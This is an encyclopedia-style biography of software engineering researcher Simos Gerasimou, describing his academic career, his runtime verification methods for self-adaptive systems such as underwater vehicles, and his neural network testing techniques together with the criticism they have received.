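# Simos Gerasimou: career and research in software engineering and trustworthy AI

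## Education, academic posts and collaborators

Simos Gerasimou is a software engineering researcher and an assistant professor at the Cyprus University of Technology in Limassol. He earned his doctorate at the University of York in England and taught there from 2019. Throughout his work, he studies how engineers can produce evidence that software is trustworthy in safety-critical systems, where failure could injure people or cause serious damage. These systems include flight controls, driverless cars, and the unmanned ships and underwater vehicles in his own experiments.

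Gerasimou's doctorate dealt with programs that adjust their own settings while they run. From 2019 he worked with colleagues in Istanbul on tests for deep neural networks. His recent papers deal with autonomous robots, which often use both kinds of software. York's staff page, *Dr Simos Gerasimou*, describes his methods as "model-based analysis, testing and formal verification", and these have changed less than the software he studies.

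### Testing, verification and assurance

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. A failed test proves that the program has a fault, but passing tests usually can't prove that it has none, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. A braking program can pass ten thousand tests and still fail on a wet road at dusk if none of the tests covered those conditions.

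In formal verification, an engineer builds a mathematical model of the states a system can be in and the possible moves between them, writes the requirement in a precise logical language, and uses a tool to calculate whether the requirement holds for everything the model allows. When chance governs the moves, the technique is called probabilistic model checking, and the result is a probability. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which the probability of success must be at least 0.96 but the model reaches only 0.85. Engineers can calculate the shortfall of 0.11 from the model, whereas test runs could only estimate it.

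The guarantee applies to the model, though, and the real system may behave differently. Gerasimou acknowledges in his doctoral thesis, *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems* (2016), that an inaccurate model can lead to invalid reasoning and incorrect decisions. The number of states also grows exponentially with the size of the system, so a check that is quick on a small design may be infeasible on a large one.

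Both difficulties get worse when the system changes while it runs. A self-adaptive system is software that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own settings or structure to keep meeting its requirements. One example in Gerasimou's thesis is an unmanned underwater vehicle that takes measurements with several sensors. If a sensor fails during a mission, the control software can switch on another or change the vehicle's speed. It does this in a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan, execute. The vehicle may therefore end up in a configuration that nobody checked before the mission. To address this, Gerasimou has the software verify a new configuration during the mission, before adopting it.

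A deep neural network raises a different problem. It consists of layers of simple computing units, called neurons, whose connection weights are learned from training data. No programmer writes the rule by which the network tells a pedestrian from a lamp post, so there is no such rule to inspect, and often no exact specification to verify against. An advertisement for doctoral students to work under Gerasimou, in the Cyprus University of Technology's *Doctoral Vacancy Announcement form*, describes two weaknesses. Small changes to the input can make a network behave erratically, and its performance can drop sharply when the data it meets in use differ from its training data. Researchers call an input adversarial when a slight alteration makes the network give a wrong answer. The advertisement also notes that companies and laboratories already use such networks in drug discovery, flight control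 and autonomous driving.

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use in a stated environment. Test results and proofs do not establish this by themselves, so the argument connects them to it through smaller claims. For example, the claim that an unmanned ship will avoid collisions might rest on the claims that its sensors detect other vessels and that its controller turns in time. Test results could support the claim about the sensors, and a verification result could support the claim about the controller. This structure mostly helps sceptical readers, who can see exactly which assumption to attack.

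### Degrees and posts

Gerasimou's career has alternated between Cyprus and York. The dates up to 2023 in this table come from the University of York, and the last row is based on documents from the Cyprus University of Technology.

| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | BSc, Computer Science | University of Cyprus |
| 2011 | MSc, Software Engineering | University of York |
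| 2011–2012 | Research associate | Cyprus University of Technology |
| 2016 | PhD, Computer Science | University of York |
| 2016–2019 | Research associate | University of York |
| 2019–2023 | Lecturer | University of York |
| From 2023 | Senior lecturer | University of York |
| From August 2025 | Assistant professor | Cyprus University of Technology |

Sources differ on the year of Gerasimou's doctorate. His thesis is dated September 2016 and York uses that year, but a biography that the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, published during his postdoctoral years gives 2017. A gap between submitting the thesis and receiving the degree would explain the difference.

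Gerasimou returned to the Cyprus University of Technology, an earlier employer, in 2025. The university's repository profile, *Gerasimou, Simos*, gives his recruitment date as 1 August 2025 and his department as Electrical Engineering, Computer Engineering and Informatics. The profile gives his status only as "staff", but the university's advertisements for doctoral students list him as a research advisor and assistant professor. An earlier round of these advertisements, the *Doctoral Vacancy Announcement*, was in circulation by November 2025 and gives the same rank.

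Gerasimou's change of title is poor evidence of a change in seniority, because British and Cypriot ranks do not correspond exactly. The new title looks like a step down because his home page at the University of York translates "senior lecturer" as "associate professor".

It is less clear whether he also kept a post at York. York's staff page shows the senior lectureship with no end date, and the university's *Automated Software Engineering Research Group* still lists him as academic staff with a York email address, but universities can be slow to update such lists, so these may be out of date. Research papers are better evidence because they give affiliations at a known date. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, April 2026) lists two affiliations for Gerasimou, the Cyprus University of Technology and York. But his paper on autonomous systems with Vázquez and Imrie, published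 at the same conference, lists only the Cypriot affiliation, as does his profile on Researchr, a site that hosts conference programmes.

A second affiliation can mean a part-time contract, an honorary title or a period of leave, or only that the work began under the earlier employer. The York group lists Richard Paige, one of Gerasimou's former supervisors there, as an honorary visiting professor, but gives Gerasimou no such title. The University of York staff directory lists him only as "Academic Staff", although it gives a rank for several of his colleagues. He therefore probably kept some connection with York after the move, at least into the spring of 2026, but it is unclear what kind, or whether his senior lectureship has formally ended.

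Gerasimou is continuing his earlier line of research in the new post. His advertisements offer two doctoral topics with two places each. One is monitoring and self-adaptation for machines that act under uncertainty, such as robots and drones, which continues the theme of his own doctorate. The other is assessing the trustworthiness of AI models, particularly deep learning. The indicative funding is about €13,000 a year plus €3,000 towards fees, for three years. Part of it may come from ASTIR, a project under the European Union's Horizon Europe research programme. According to *AI-augmented engineering for smart robotics software*, a project summary from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, ASTIR will build AI-assisted tools for engineers who write and maintain robot software, and test them on service robots, manufacturing robots and drones. PAL Robotics, a robot maker in the project,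 lists York among the partners, so ASTIR gives Gerasimou a working link with his former department, whatever his formal position there.

### Research groups and the defence laboratory

As a doctoral student, Gerasimou belonged to York's Enterprise Systems group. He was then a research associate in the High-Integrity Systems Engineering group, according to his Eclipse Foundation biography, and York now lists him under Automated Software Engineering. The Automated Software Engineering group appears to be the successor to Enterprise Systems, because its members and affiliates include four people whom Gerasimou thanks in his thesis as Enterprise Systems colleagues: Konstantinos Barmpis, Antonio Garcia-Dominguez, Ran Wei and Athanasios Zolotas.

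The Automated Software Engineering group specialises in model-driven engineering. Its members build and analyse models of a program before anyone writes it, and where possible they generate the code from the models automatically. Dimitris Kolovos, a professor at the University of York since 2017, leads the group. The group releases its tools as open-source software, and its industrial partners include Rolls-Royce and the defence company Leonardo.

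The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence, supported Gerasimou's doctorate financially. Dstl's technical partner on the project was Alec Banks, whom Gerasimou credits with insights that "shaped and considerably improved" the thesis. Banks also co-authored two of the three published conference papers on which the thesis draws.

Gerasimou's next project also involved Dstl. On his York page *Collaborators*, Richard Paige lists him as a research associate on the "Technical Obsolescence project with Dstl", supervised jointly by Paige and Kolovos. The project dealt with safety-related software in aircraft, which can stay in service for decades, far longer than the makers of a software component may want to maintain it. The researchers studied strategies for managing this obsolescence and ways to automate the repairs.

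Software libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other programs call, are a common source of trouble. When a library's makers abandon it or change how programs must call it, every program that depends on it needs changes, and making them by hand is slow and error-prone. *On Software Modernisation due to Library Obsolescence* (2018), by Gerasimou, Maria Kechagia and colleagues, proposes a four-step method for updating such programs. Developers analyse the source code, visualise the areas that depend most heavily on the old library, transform the code and verify the modified system. Kechagia was then at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, and the other authors include Kolovos and Paige.

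This subject shares a difficulty with self-adaptive systems, which is that evidence about one version of a program may not apply to the next. Whether a vehicle reconfigures itself in seconds or a maintenance team replaces a library after fifteen years, somebody has to show that the old assurances still hold for the changed system.

### Collaborators

Gerasimou has published nearly all his work with co-authors, most consistently Radu Calinescu, who supervised his thesis. Calinescu co-wrote all three conference papers the thesis draws on, the earliest from 2014, and was still writing with Gerasimou in 2026, on *Mind the Prompt*. He works on formal methods for adaptive and dependable systems. He took his doctorate at Oxford and taught at Aston University before joining York in 2012, according to the University of York's *Prof Radu Calinescu*. He belongs to the High-Integrity Systems Engineering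 group and, according to the university's *Resilient autonomous systems*, has led a publicly funded research centre on how autonomous systems withstand disruption and recover from it. A profile by the AI Standards Hub also lists Dstl among his funders.

In the thesis, Gerasimou credits four other collaborators with contributing to the last part of the doctorate, ENTRUST, a method for building a self-adaptive system together with its assurance case. Danny Weyns, then at Linnaeus University in Sweden, and his colleague Usman Iftikhar developed the software that runs the controller's verified models directly. Some of the templates for those models are based on earlier work by Weyns. Tim Kelly and Ibrahim Habli, both of York, worked with Gerasimou on the assurance argument, producing a reusable pattern that engineers fill in for a particular system. The pattern is drawn in Goal Structuring Notation,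 a diagram language for setting out claims and the evidence for them.

Gerasimou worked on neural networks with Hasan Ferit Eniser and Alper Sen, who were then at Bogazici University in Istanbul and had not taken part in the doctoral research. Together they developed DeepFault and DeepImportance, two methods that use the activity of individual neurons to guide or judge the testing of a network. They carried over from conventional software engineering the practice of asking how thoroughly a set of tests has exercised the system being tested.

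Younger York researchers often lead the most recent papers. Gricel Vázquez, a research associate in the Automated Software Engineering group, is first author of both April 2026 papers. They appeared at the International Conference on Software Engineering for Adaptive and Self-Managing Systems, where Gerasimou had presented the first results of his doctorate twelve years earlier. He was one of the conference's organisers in 2026. His York home page names two European projects on people working alongside robots and AI, SOPRANO and AI4Work.

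## Doctoral research on self-adaptive software

In his thesis, Gerasimou checks new configurations with runtime quantitative verification (RQV). The software repeatedly runs a probabilistic model checker during operation and uses the results to choose its next configuration. Calinescu, one of the originators of RQV, had already made the case for it with Ghezzi and Kwiatkowska in *Self-adaptive software needs quantitative verification at runtime* (2012). But RQV was fast enough only for small systems, and most of the thesis is about making it faster.

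### How runtime quantitative verification works

RQV relies on a Markov model, which is a set of states with a probability attached to each possible move between them. The probabilities of the moves out of a state add up to 1, and the next move depends only on the current state. The model checker finds the probability of a path by multiplying the probabilities of its moves, and the probability of reaching a state by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that lead there.

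Suppose a program calls two online services in sequence, and both calls must succeed with probability at least 0.96. The first service has a reliability of 0.98. RQV then works as follows:

1. The software monitors both services and finds that the second now succeeds only 97% of the time.
2. It updates the model by entering 0.97 as the probability of moving from "first call succeeded" to "both calls succeeded".
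3. It checks the requirement. Only one path leads to success, and its probability is 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506, which is too low.
4. It repeats the calculation for the available alternatives. Another provider of the second service has a reliability of 0.99, which gives 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702 and meets the requirement.
5. It applies the new configuration by sending later calls to that provider.

This example needs only multiplication, but most models contain loops. Gerasimou describes a train-booking website whose customers can go back and search again as often as they like, so infinitely many paths end in a purchase. The model checker accounts for all of these paths by solving a set of linear equations, one for each state. With the probabilities in the thesis, a customer has a 0.087 probability of completing a purchase within three steps and a probability of about 0.93 of eventually completing one.

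Several configurations often meet the requirements, so the software needs a rule for choosing among them. The main test case in the thesis is a simulation of the underwater vehicle, whose sensors all measure the same property of the sea, such as its salinity. For every 100 metres travelled, the vehicle must take at least 300 accurate measurements and its sensors may use at most 400 joules. It must also have at least a 95% chance of an accurate measurement in the first second. Going faster makes the sensors less accurate and leaves less time to measure each stretch of water. The controller discards every combination of sensors and speed that breaks a requirement, then picks the one with the best weighted score for high speed and low energy use.

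In one simulated mission, two of the three sensors degraded at the same time. The vehicle switched them off and slowed down considerably so that the remaining sensor could still take enough measurements per 100 metres. It sped up again as the others recovered.

### Why the method was slow

The size of the model is one obstacle. Each sensor in the underwater vehicle has a model with five states, and the model of the whole vehicle needs a state for every combination, so three sensors give 125 states and six give 15,625. Models of larger software systems have far more states. Gerasimou cites one with 176 trillion, for a cloud service with four servers, two copies of a web application and two of a database.

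The other obstacle is the number of configurations, because standard RQV checks every alternative after each change. Even if one check takes a fraction of a second, checking them all can take far too long for a vehicle that has just lost a sensor. Six sensors give about 1.6 × 10²⁰ combinations of sensor rates, sensor settings and speeds, even when rates and speeds are rounded to two decimal places.

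### Caching, lookahead and nearly-optimal reconfiguration

*Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification using Caching, Lookahead, and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration* (Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks, 2014) used three techniques already common elsewhere in software engineering to reduce the number of checks.

Caching means storing recent verification results. If the same sensor rates and settings come up again, the controller looks up the result instead of recalculating it. When the cache is full, the controller discards the result that has gone unused the longest.

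Limited lookahead uses idle processor time to verify situations close to the present one, such as slightly lower sensor rates. If one of them occurs, the result is already in the cache. This works only if changes are usually small.

Nearly-optimal reconfiguration stops the search early. During a short learning period, the controller records the best and worst scores among valid configurations. After that, it accepts the first valid configuration whose score reaches a threshold, set in the experiments at 90% of the way from worst to best. If the scores ran from 1.5 to 5.5, for example, it would accept the first valid configuration scoring at least 5.1. The vehicle loses some efficiency but still meets every requirement.

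In the thesis, Gerasimou tested these techniques on a simulated three-sensor vehicle over 2,000 verification steps, one every five seconds. He programmed sensor failures and sharp drops in performance into the mission, and made the sensor rates fluctuate during normal operation. When these fluctuations were at most 2%, the techniques needed 5.2% to 7.6% as many verification operations as standard RQV. Response times stayed below 17.5% of that of standard RQV, except during the learning period of nearly-optimal reconfiguration.

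Fluctuations of up to 10% made old results less useful, and cache size began to matter. The table shows the number of verification operations in that test as a percentage of the number for standard RQV.

| Technique | 10,000 stored results | 100,000 stored results | 1,000,000 stored results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching | 58.6% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Lookahead with caching | 58.6% | 30.1% | 17.6% |
| Nearly-optimal reconfiguration with caching | 19–23% | 19–23% | 19–23% |

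The lookahead figures leave out the checks that the controller ran in its idle time, so they cover only the work that remained when the vehicle needed a decision. The total computing load was higher. Nearly-optimal reconfiguration does save work overall and hardly depends on the cache, but in the test with small fluctuations its configurations had an average cost 28.3% higher than the optimal ones. With six sensors, the difference rose to 34.2%.

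These techniques are simple to add and greatly reduce the number of operations, but they don't solve the underlying problem. The best result is roughly a nineteenfold reduction, while each extra sensor multiplies the number of states by five, so two more sensors would more than cancel the gain.

### EvoChecker and DECIDE

EvoChecker is a tool for systems with too many configurations to check one by one. One of its test cases was a foreign exchange service that monitors exchange rates and trades currency when a trader's conditions are met. The service was based on a real system at a European brokerage. Each of its six component services can have several interchangeable providers. A configuration specifies which providers to use, and whether to pick one at random with set probabilities or try them in a fixed order until one succeeds. The smallest version has about 8.5 × 10³¹ configurations.

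EvoChecker searches this space with an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with random configurations and scores each one with the model checker. It then combines settings from high-scoring configurations, changes a few settings at random, and keeps the best results for the next round. One version gives a human expert the best available trade-offs, for example between cost and reliability. Another version chooses automatically and can start its search from configurations that worked after earlier changes.

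Gerasimou tested how close EvoChecker comes to the true optimum by cutting the underwater vehicle down to two working sensors, which made an exhaustive search possible. In the three changes tested, EvoChecker found configurations that met the requirements at a cost within 9% of the optimum, using about a hundredth of the time and memory of the exhaustive search. This result doesn't show how close EvoChecker gets on larger systems, where the optimum is unknown. The model checker still checks any configuration EvoChecker returns, but the search may miss a valid one.

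DECIDE lets distributed systems, such as a group of underwater vehicles on a joint mission, adapt without a central controller. A central controller would have to verify one enormous model of the whole group, and if the controller failed, the group could no longer adapt. Instead, each vehicle uses RQV on its own model to draw up a short list of possible contributions, such as 190 accurate measurements a minute using 270 joules. The vehicles exchange these lists and each solves the same optimisation problem with the same data, so they all arrive at the same division of work. After that, each vehicle only has to keep verifying that it can deliver its own share.

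In one simulated mission, three vehicles together had to take at least 1,000 accurate measurements a minute. Their initial shares were 384, 190 and 441. When a sensor on the first vehicle degraded badly, the vehicles exchanged new information and changed the shares to 189, 396 and 447. Gerasimou proves that if every vehicle delivers its share, the group meets its requirements. A vehicle isn't certain to deliver its share, because its list assumes that sensor rates stay within an expected range. Engineers choose the confidence level they require, for example 95%.

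DECIDE's main result is that it scales well to larger groups of vehicles. Centralised RQV took over 4,200 seconds for two vehicles and would have taken an estimated 983.5 days for three. With DECIDE, dividing the work took less than 200 milliseconds even for 32 vehicles, and the time for each vehicle's own checks didn't increase with group size. A three-vehicle group used only 18% to 21% more energy than an idealised system with perfect information.

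### ENTRUST and assurance cases that change at run time

Faster verification helps a system choose a configuration, but a regulator or customer also needs a reason to trust the choice. For an ordinary system, engineers can complete the assurance case before the system goes into service. For a self-adaptive one, part of the evidence doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows which configurations it will use. ENTRUST produces the rest of the evidence during operation. It has six stages, four before the system starts and two while it runs:

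1. Engineers build two sets of models. One describes the controller's monitor, analyse, plan and execute steps. The other consists of Markov models of the controlled system and its surroundings, with blanks for values that only monitoring can supply.
2. They verify the controller models with a model checker called UPPAAL. It checks nine general properties, for example that the controller never gets stuck and that it eventually carries out every plan it makes.
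3. They assemble the working controller. A program called a virtual machine runs the verified models directly, so nobody has to translate them into code and risk adding errors.
4. They fill in as much as they can of a standard assurance argument. Its main claim is that the system meets its critical requirements, either in its current configuration or by changing to another. Claims that depend on the configuration in use keep an empty slot for evidence.
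5. The system runs and uses RQV to adapt. Each change of configuration produces new verification results.
6. The software puts these results into the empty slots, which completes the argument for the current configuration. It updates the argument after later changes.

For the underwater vehicle, one slot concerns the requirement to take at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres. The evidence is a calculation based on the sensor rates at that moment, so it has to change when a sensor degrades. If the controller finds no suitable configuration within ten seconds, it stops the vehicle until the sensors recover or an operator sends instructions.

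Gerasimou and his collaborators tested ENTRUST by building controllers for the underwater vehicle and the foreign exchange service. He reports that both controllers ran correctly and that the assurance arguments were valid. The computing time was acceptable for small and medium-sized systems, but larger ones would need faster forms of RQV, such as EvoChecker or DECIDE. Success in two such different applications is reasonable evidence that the method isn't tied to one kind of software. But the method's scope is narrow. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), a later paper on it, assumes that the controlled system and its requirements are already correct, and deals only with the controller and its adaptation decisions.

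### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee holds only for the model, so a small error in the model can cause the controller to miss a broken requirement. Suppose that in the two-service example, the replacement's true reliability is 0.97, not 0.99. The controller calculates a success probability of 0.9702 and keeps the configuration, but the program's true success probability is 0.9506. This mistake is easy to make because a service with a reliability of 0.97 has about a one in five chance of failing no more than once in 100 calls, which would make it look at least 99% reliable. More calls give a better estimate, but the service may change in the meantime. Gerasimou treats accurate modelling as outside the scope of the thesis and refers to other researchers' techniques for it, though his later work on robots addresses the problem with Bayesian estimation.

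The structure of a model can also be wrong. Because a Markov model has no memory, it needs extra states to record the age of a sensor that becomes more likely to fail as it gets older. If engineers leave these states out, even an exact calculation will describe a sensor that doesn't age.

ENTRUST has the same weakness, since the evidence it adds at run time comes from these models. An error in a model therefore carries over into the assurance case. The argument also depends on the virtual machine and on PRISM, the probabilistic model checker, whose correctness is supported by testing rather than proof.

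Timing also limits the guarantee, because a system can break its requirements between a change and the controller's response. In the DECIDE experiments, recovery took up to 5.8 seconds when each vehicle ran its checks every five seconds. Gerasimou therefore excludes systems that have strict real-time deadlines or need several checks a second. He also assumes that every system has a safe fallback configuration, such as stopping and waiting, which a survey vehicle can usually do but an aircraft can't.

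The experiments were simulations or prototypes. The vehicle's sensor model uses information about real underwater sensors, and a currency-trading expert helped with the foreign exchange model, but Gerasimou chose the failures that the systems had to handle. He therefore describes his results in the thesis abstract as "subject to the adaptation scenarios used in the evaluation". This limitation affects the safety findings more than the findings on speed, because failures at sea may not resemble the ones he programmed, while speed depends mainly on the size of the models and the number of checks.

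## Testing deep neural networks from 2019

ENTRUST and the other methods from Gerasimou's doctorate depend on models that engineers write by hand. Engineers don't specify a neural network's behaviour this way, so when Gerasimou began working on networks with Eniser and Sen, they turned to testing.

Engineers use a test adequacy criterion to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a system. For ordinary programs, this is often code coverage, the share of statements or branches that the tests execute. Safety standards rely on code coverage. As Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues explain in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), the road vehicle standard ISO 26262 calls for statement coverage even for the least critical components. For the most critical ones, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

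Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The software that runs the network does much the same arithmetic for every input, so processing one photograph can execute nearly every line. The network's learned behavior is stored in its weights, and even LeNet, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, has more than 60,000 of them. Yet a network that steers a car needs test evidence at least as much as a conventional braking program does.

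In one sentence of the introduction to *DeepFault*, Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) write that systems based on neural networks should "arguably" receive permission for public use only after showing high levels of trustworthiness. The sentence leaves open how much trustworthiness is enough and who would grant the permission. Gerasimou's University of York page lists trustworthy AI among his research interests, but not regulation.

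### DeepFault: looking for badly trained neurons

Programmers have long used fault localisation to find bugs. They run many tests and look for lines of code that run often in failed tests and rarely in passed ones. DeepFault applies this idea to neurons. It counts a neuron as active when its output exceeds a threshold, and records how often the neuron is active when the network is right and when it is wrong. A formula then turns these counts into a suspiciousness score for each neuron.

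Suppose a network classifies 100 images and gets 10 wrong. One neuron is active in 8 of the 10 failures and 20 of the 90 successes. DeepFault can use any of three formulas:

- Tarantula compares the two rates: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.222) = 0.78.
- Ochiai divides the 8 failures by the square root of all failures times all activations: 8 / √(10 × 28) = 0.48.
- DStar cubes the 8 failures and divides by the cases that don't fit the pattern, which are the 20 successes with the neuron active and the 2 failures without it: 512 / 22 = 23.3.

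DStar has no upper limit, so its scores are meaningful only for ranking neurons. The formulas can give very different results, as two more neurons from the same imaginary test show.

| When the neuron is active | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 failures, 20 of 90 successes | 0.78 | 0.48 | 23.3 |
| Always | 0.50 | 0.32 | 11.1 |
| 1 of 10 failures, no successes | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

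Tarantula gives the last neuron the highest possible score on the strength of a single failure, while DStar almost ignores it.

DeepFault then alters images that the network classified correctly. It uses gradient ascent, shifting each pixel in the direction that makes the most suspicious neurons more active on average. No pixel may change by more than 10% of its range, so the image looks almost the same to a person. If the network misclassifies these images more often than images altered to activate randomly chosen neurons, the ranking has identified neurons linked to the network's errors.

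Eniser and colleagues tried this on six small networks. Three classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images, and three sorted colour pictures from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as dogs and cars. The table shows the share of altered images that four of the networks each still classified correctly when DeepFault excited ten neurons.

| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar | Random neurons |
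|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 30 neurons | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 25 neurons | 40% | 23% | 26% | 86% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 20 neurons | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 128 neurons | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |

All three formulas easily beat random selection on MNIST, but DStar did no better than random on CIFAR-10. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, DStar mostly selected neurons in the early layers, which have less influence on the final decision. Ochiai's advantage also nearly disappeared on that network, where accuracy was 88%, compared with 91% for random neurons.

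These results show that targeting certain neurons is an effective way to fool a network. They are weaker evidence that those neurons caused the original mistakes. Nobody knew beforehand which neurons were badly trained, so the findings could not be checked against known faults. Repairing the neurons to see whether the mistakes disappeared would have been a more direct test, but Eniser and colleagues left that to future work.

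Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021) point out in *DeepLocalize* that a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean a bug, because no network classifies everything correctly. They looked for faults in layers and training settings, such as an unsuitable learning rate, and tested their tool on 40 faulty models that programmers had posted online. These models came with known corrections, so the researchers could check the tool's results. It identified 34 models as faulty and found the cause in 21.

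Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) compared DeepFault with their own method in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*. They object that DeepFault analyses neurons one at a time, although an error in one neuron spreads to others, and that its activity threshold is arbitrary. Their method follows whole pathways through the network and reached a fault detection rate of 96.75%, against 89.90% for DeepFault. But when they combined pathways with ordinary gradient ascent, the rate was only 60.61%. Most of their gain therefore depends on a new way of altering the images, which excites the neurons along a path one after another.

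### DeepImportance and Importance-Driven Coverage

DeepFault looks for weak spots, but it doesn't measure whether a test set is thorough. The first measure designed for this purpose in networks was neuron coverage, which dates from 2017. It is the share of neurons whose activity exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Gerasimou and colleagues object that it treats all neurons alike, whether or not they matter to the decision. DeepImportance, their alternative, concentrates on the few that matter most:

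1. It traces each decision backwards through the network and gives every neuron a relevance score, its share of the credit for the output.
2. It adds up these scores over the training images and selects the top *m* neurons in one layer, normally the last one before the output.
3. It sorts each selected neuron's activity levels into clusters, such as "low" and "high". A statistical index of how well separated the clusters are determines their number.
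4. It lists every possible combination of clusters across the selected neurons. Importance-Driven Coverage (IDC) is the share of these combinations that the test set triggers.

The first step uses an existing technique, layer-wise relevance propagation. A neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, aⱼ is its activity, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and the inner sum runs over all the neurons that feed k. If a neuron has a relevance of 4 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive relevances of 3 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the method only divides up the original output value.

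The choice of *m* limits how much coverage a test set can reach. Six neurons with two clusters each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Using all 84 neurons in the layer before the output of LeNet-5, another digit-reading network, would give 2⁸⁴, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵. Each image triggers exactly one combination, so the 10,000 MNIST test images could cover only a negligible fraction of them. In the experiments, twelve neurons gave up to 69,984 combinations, of which 10,000 images could cover at most about 14%. Some combinations may also be impossible for any real image to trigger.

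Gerasimou and colleagues first checked that the method identifies influential neurons. They altered the most relevant pixels of each image and measured how much the neurons' activity changed. In LeNet-4, the activity of the selected neurons changed by 4.79 on average, compared with 1.09 for randomly chosen neurons. This check is partly circular because they used relevance propagation to choose both the pixels and the neurons.

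Next, they tested whether IDC responds to meaningful variety. They enlarged each test set with copies of its images, altering either random pixels or the most relevant ones. The table gives IDC for six neurons, with the standard deviation over five runs, for LeNet-4 and for Dave-2, an Nvidia network that predicts steering angles.

| Test set | LeNet-4 | Dave-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8% (±2.7) | 19.1% (±0.7) |
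| With copies altered in random pixels | 64.2% (±2.7) | 26.0% (±1.1) |
| With copies altered in relevant pixels | 65.8% (±2.7) | 28.5% (±1.1) |

Adding images can never lower IDC, because a combination stays covered once an image has triggered it. Some rise over the original set is therefore likely whatever the new images show, so the useful comparison is between the last two rows. For LeNet-4 the difference is 1.6 points, less than the standard deviation of either figure. If the six neurons had only 64 combinations, 1.6 points would equal one combination.

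Still, IDC probably responds more to relevant pixels, but only slightly. The set with relevant pixels altered scored higher on all five networks tested, and the gap for Dave-2 is more than twice the standard deviation. The two sets' scores may also have risen and fallen together from run to run, in which case the difference within each run varied less than these deviations suggest.

The evidence that IDC detects faults is weaker. On LeNet-4, adding images with random noise raised coverage from 58.8% to 62.0%, although networks classified such images correctly 97.4% of the time on average. Adding adversarial images from the well-known Carlini & Wagner attack raised it to 62.8%, less than a point higher than with noise. Three other attacks raised it to between 64.7% and 66.5%. But even a large difference would only show that adversarial images trigger new combinations. To show that coverage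 predicts faults, researchers would have to compare many test sets and find that those with higher coverage reveal more faults.

The score also depends on which layer engineers measure. With four neurons, the original LeNet-4 test set scored 33.9% in the first layer that Gerasimou and colleagues examined and 86.0% in the last. All five networks are also small. The largest, Dave-2, has about 2.1 million adjustable parameters, whereas large modern networks have billions.

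### What DeepKnowledge changed

In *DeepKnowledge*, Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2024) kept the clusters and combinations but looked for neurons that remain useful when the data change. To find them, DeepKnowledge shows the network a second, unfamiliar dataset. For example, it might show pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits.

For each neuron, DeepKnowledge records which images activate it most in each dataset and measures the distance between the two patterns on a scale from 0 to 1. It keeps neurons with a distance of roughly 0.01 to 0.05 that also respond to a larger number of different images in the new dataset than in the old one. The coverage score is again the share of cluster combinations that the tests trigger.

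Missaoui and colleagues also used the selected neurons to choose extra training images. Retraining with these images raised the accuracy of LeNet-1, the smallest digit-recognition network, from 97.75% to 98.84%, while images chosen with random neurons lowered it to 91.69%. The gain was sometimes tiny on other networks, such as a larger one that recognizes house numbers, where accuracy rose from 95.77% to 95.90%.

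The choice of second dataset greatly affected the score. When Missaoui and colleagues replaced the clothing pictures with handwritten letters and digits, the number of selected neurons in LeNet-1 fell from 29 to 12, and coverage in one setting rose from 30.23% to 71.43%. The test images were the same, so the increase does not reflect a difference in their quality. Missaoui and colleagues recommend choosing a second dataset of the same broad kind as the first.

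Their experiments also show that IDC scores are hard to compare across studies. They report an IDC of 3.12%, or 2 combinations out of 64, for six neurons in LeNet-4 on the MNIST tests, where the 2020 experiments gave 58.8%. The two teams may have trained the network differently or measured different layers, but an engineer who saw only the scores would draw opposite conclusions about the same standard test set.

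### The dispute over coverage

Other researchers had doubted the whole approach since before DeepKnowledge. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) correlated several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of fault detection. The paper considered IDC but left it out of the experiment, so the result is only indirect evidence against IDC. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found that coverage was also a poor guide to which tests to run first, though the paper was proposing a competing method.

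Many supporters of coverage responded by designing finer measures. One of these, Neuron Path Coverage, follows influential neurons through several layers. Its developers compared it with IDC in *NPC* (2022), using their own version of the software. They replaced between 1% and 10% of 1,000 test images with images that the network got wrong. IDC often failed to rise steadily as the errors increased, while Neuron Path Coverage was more stable.

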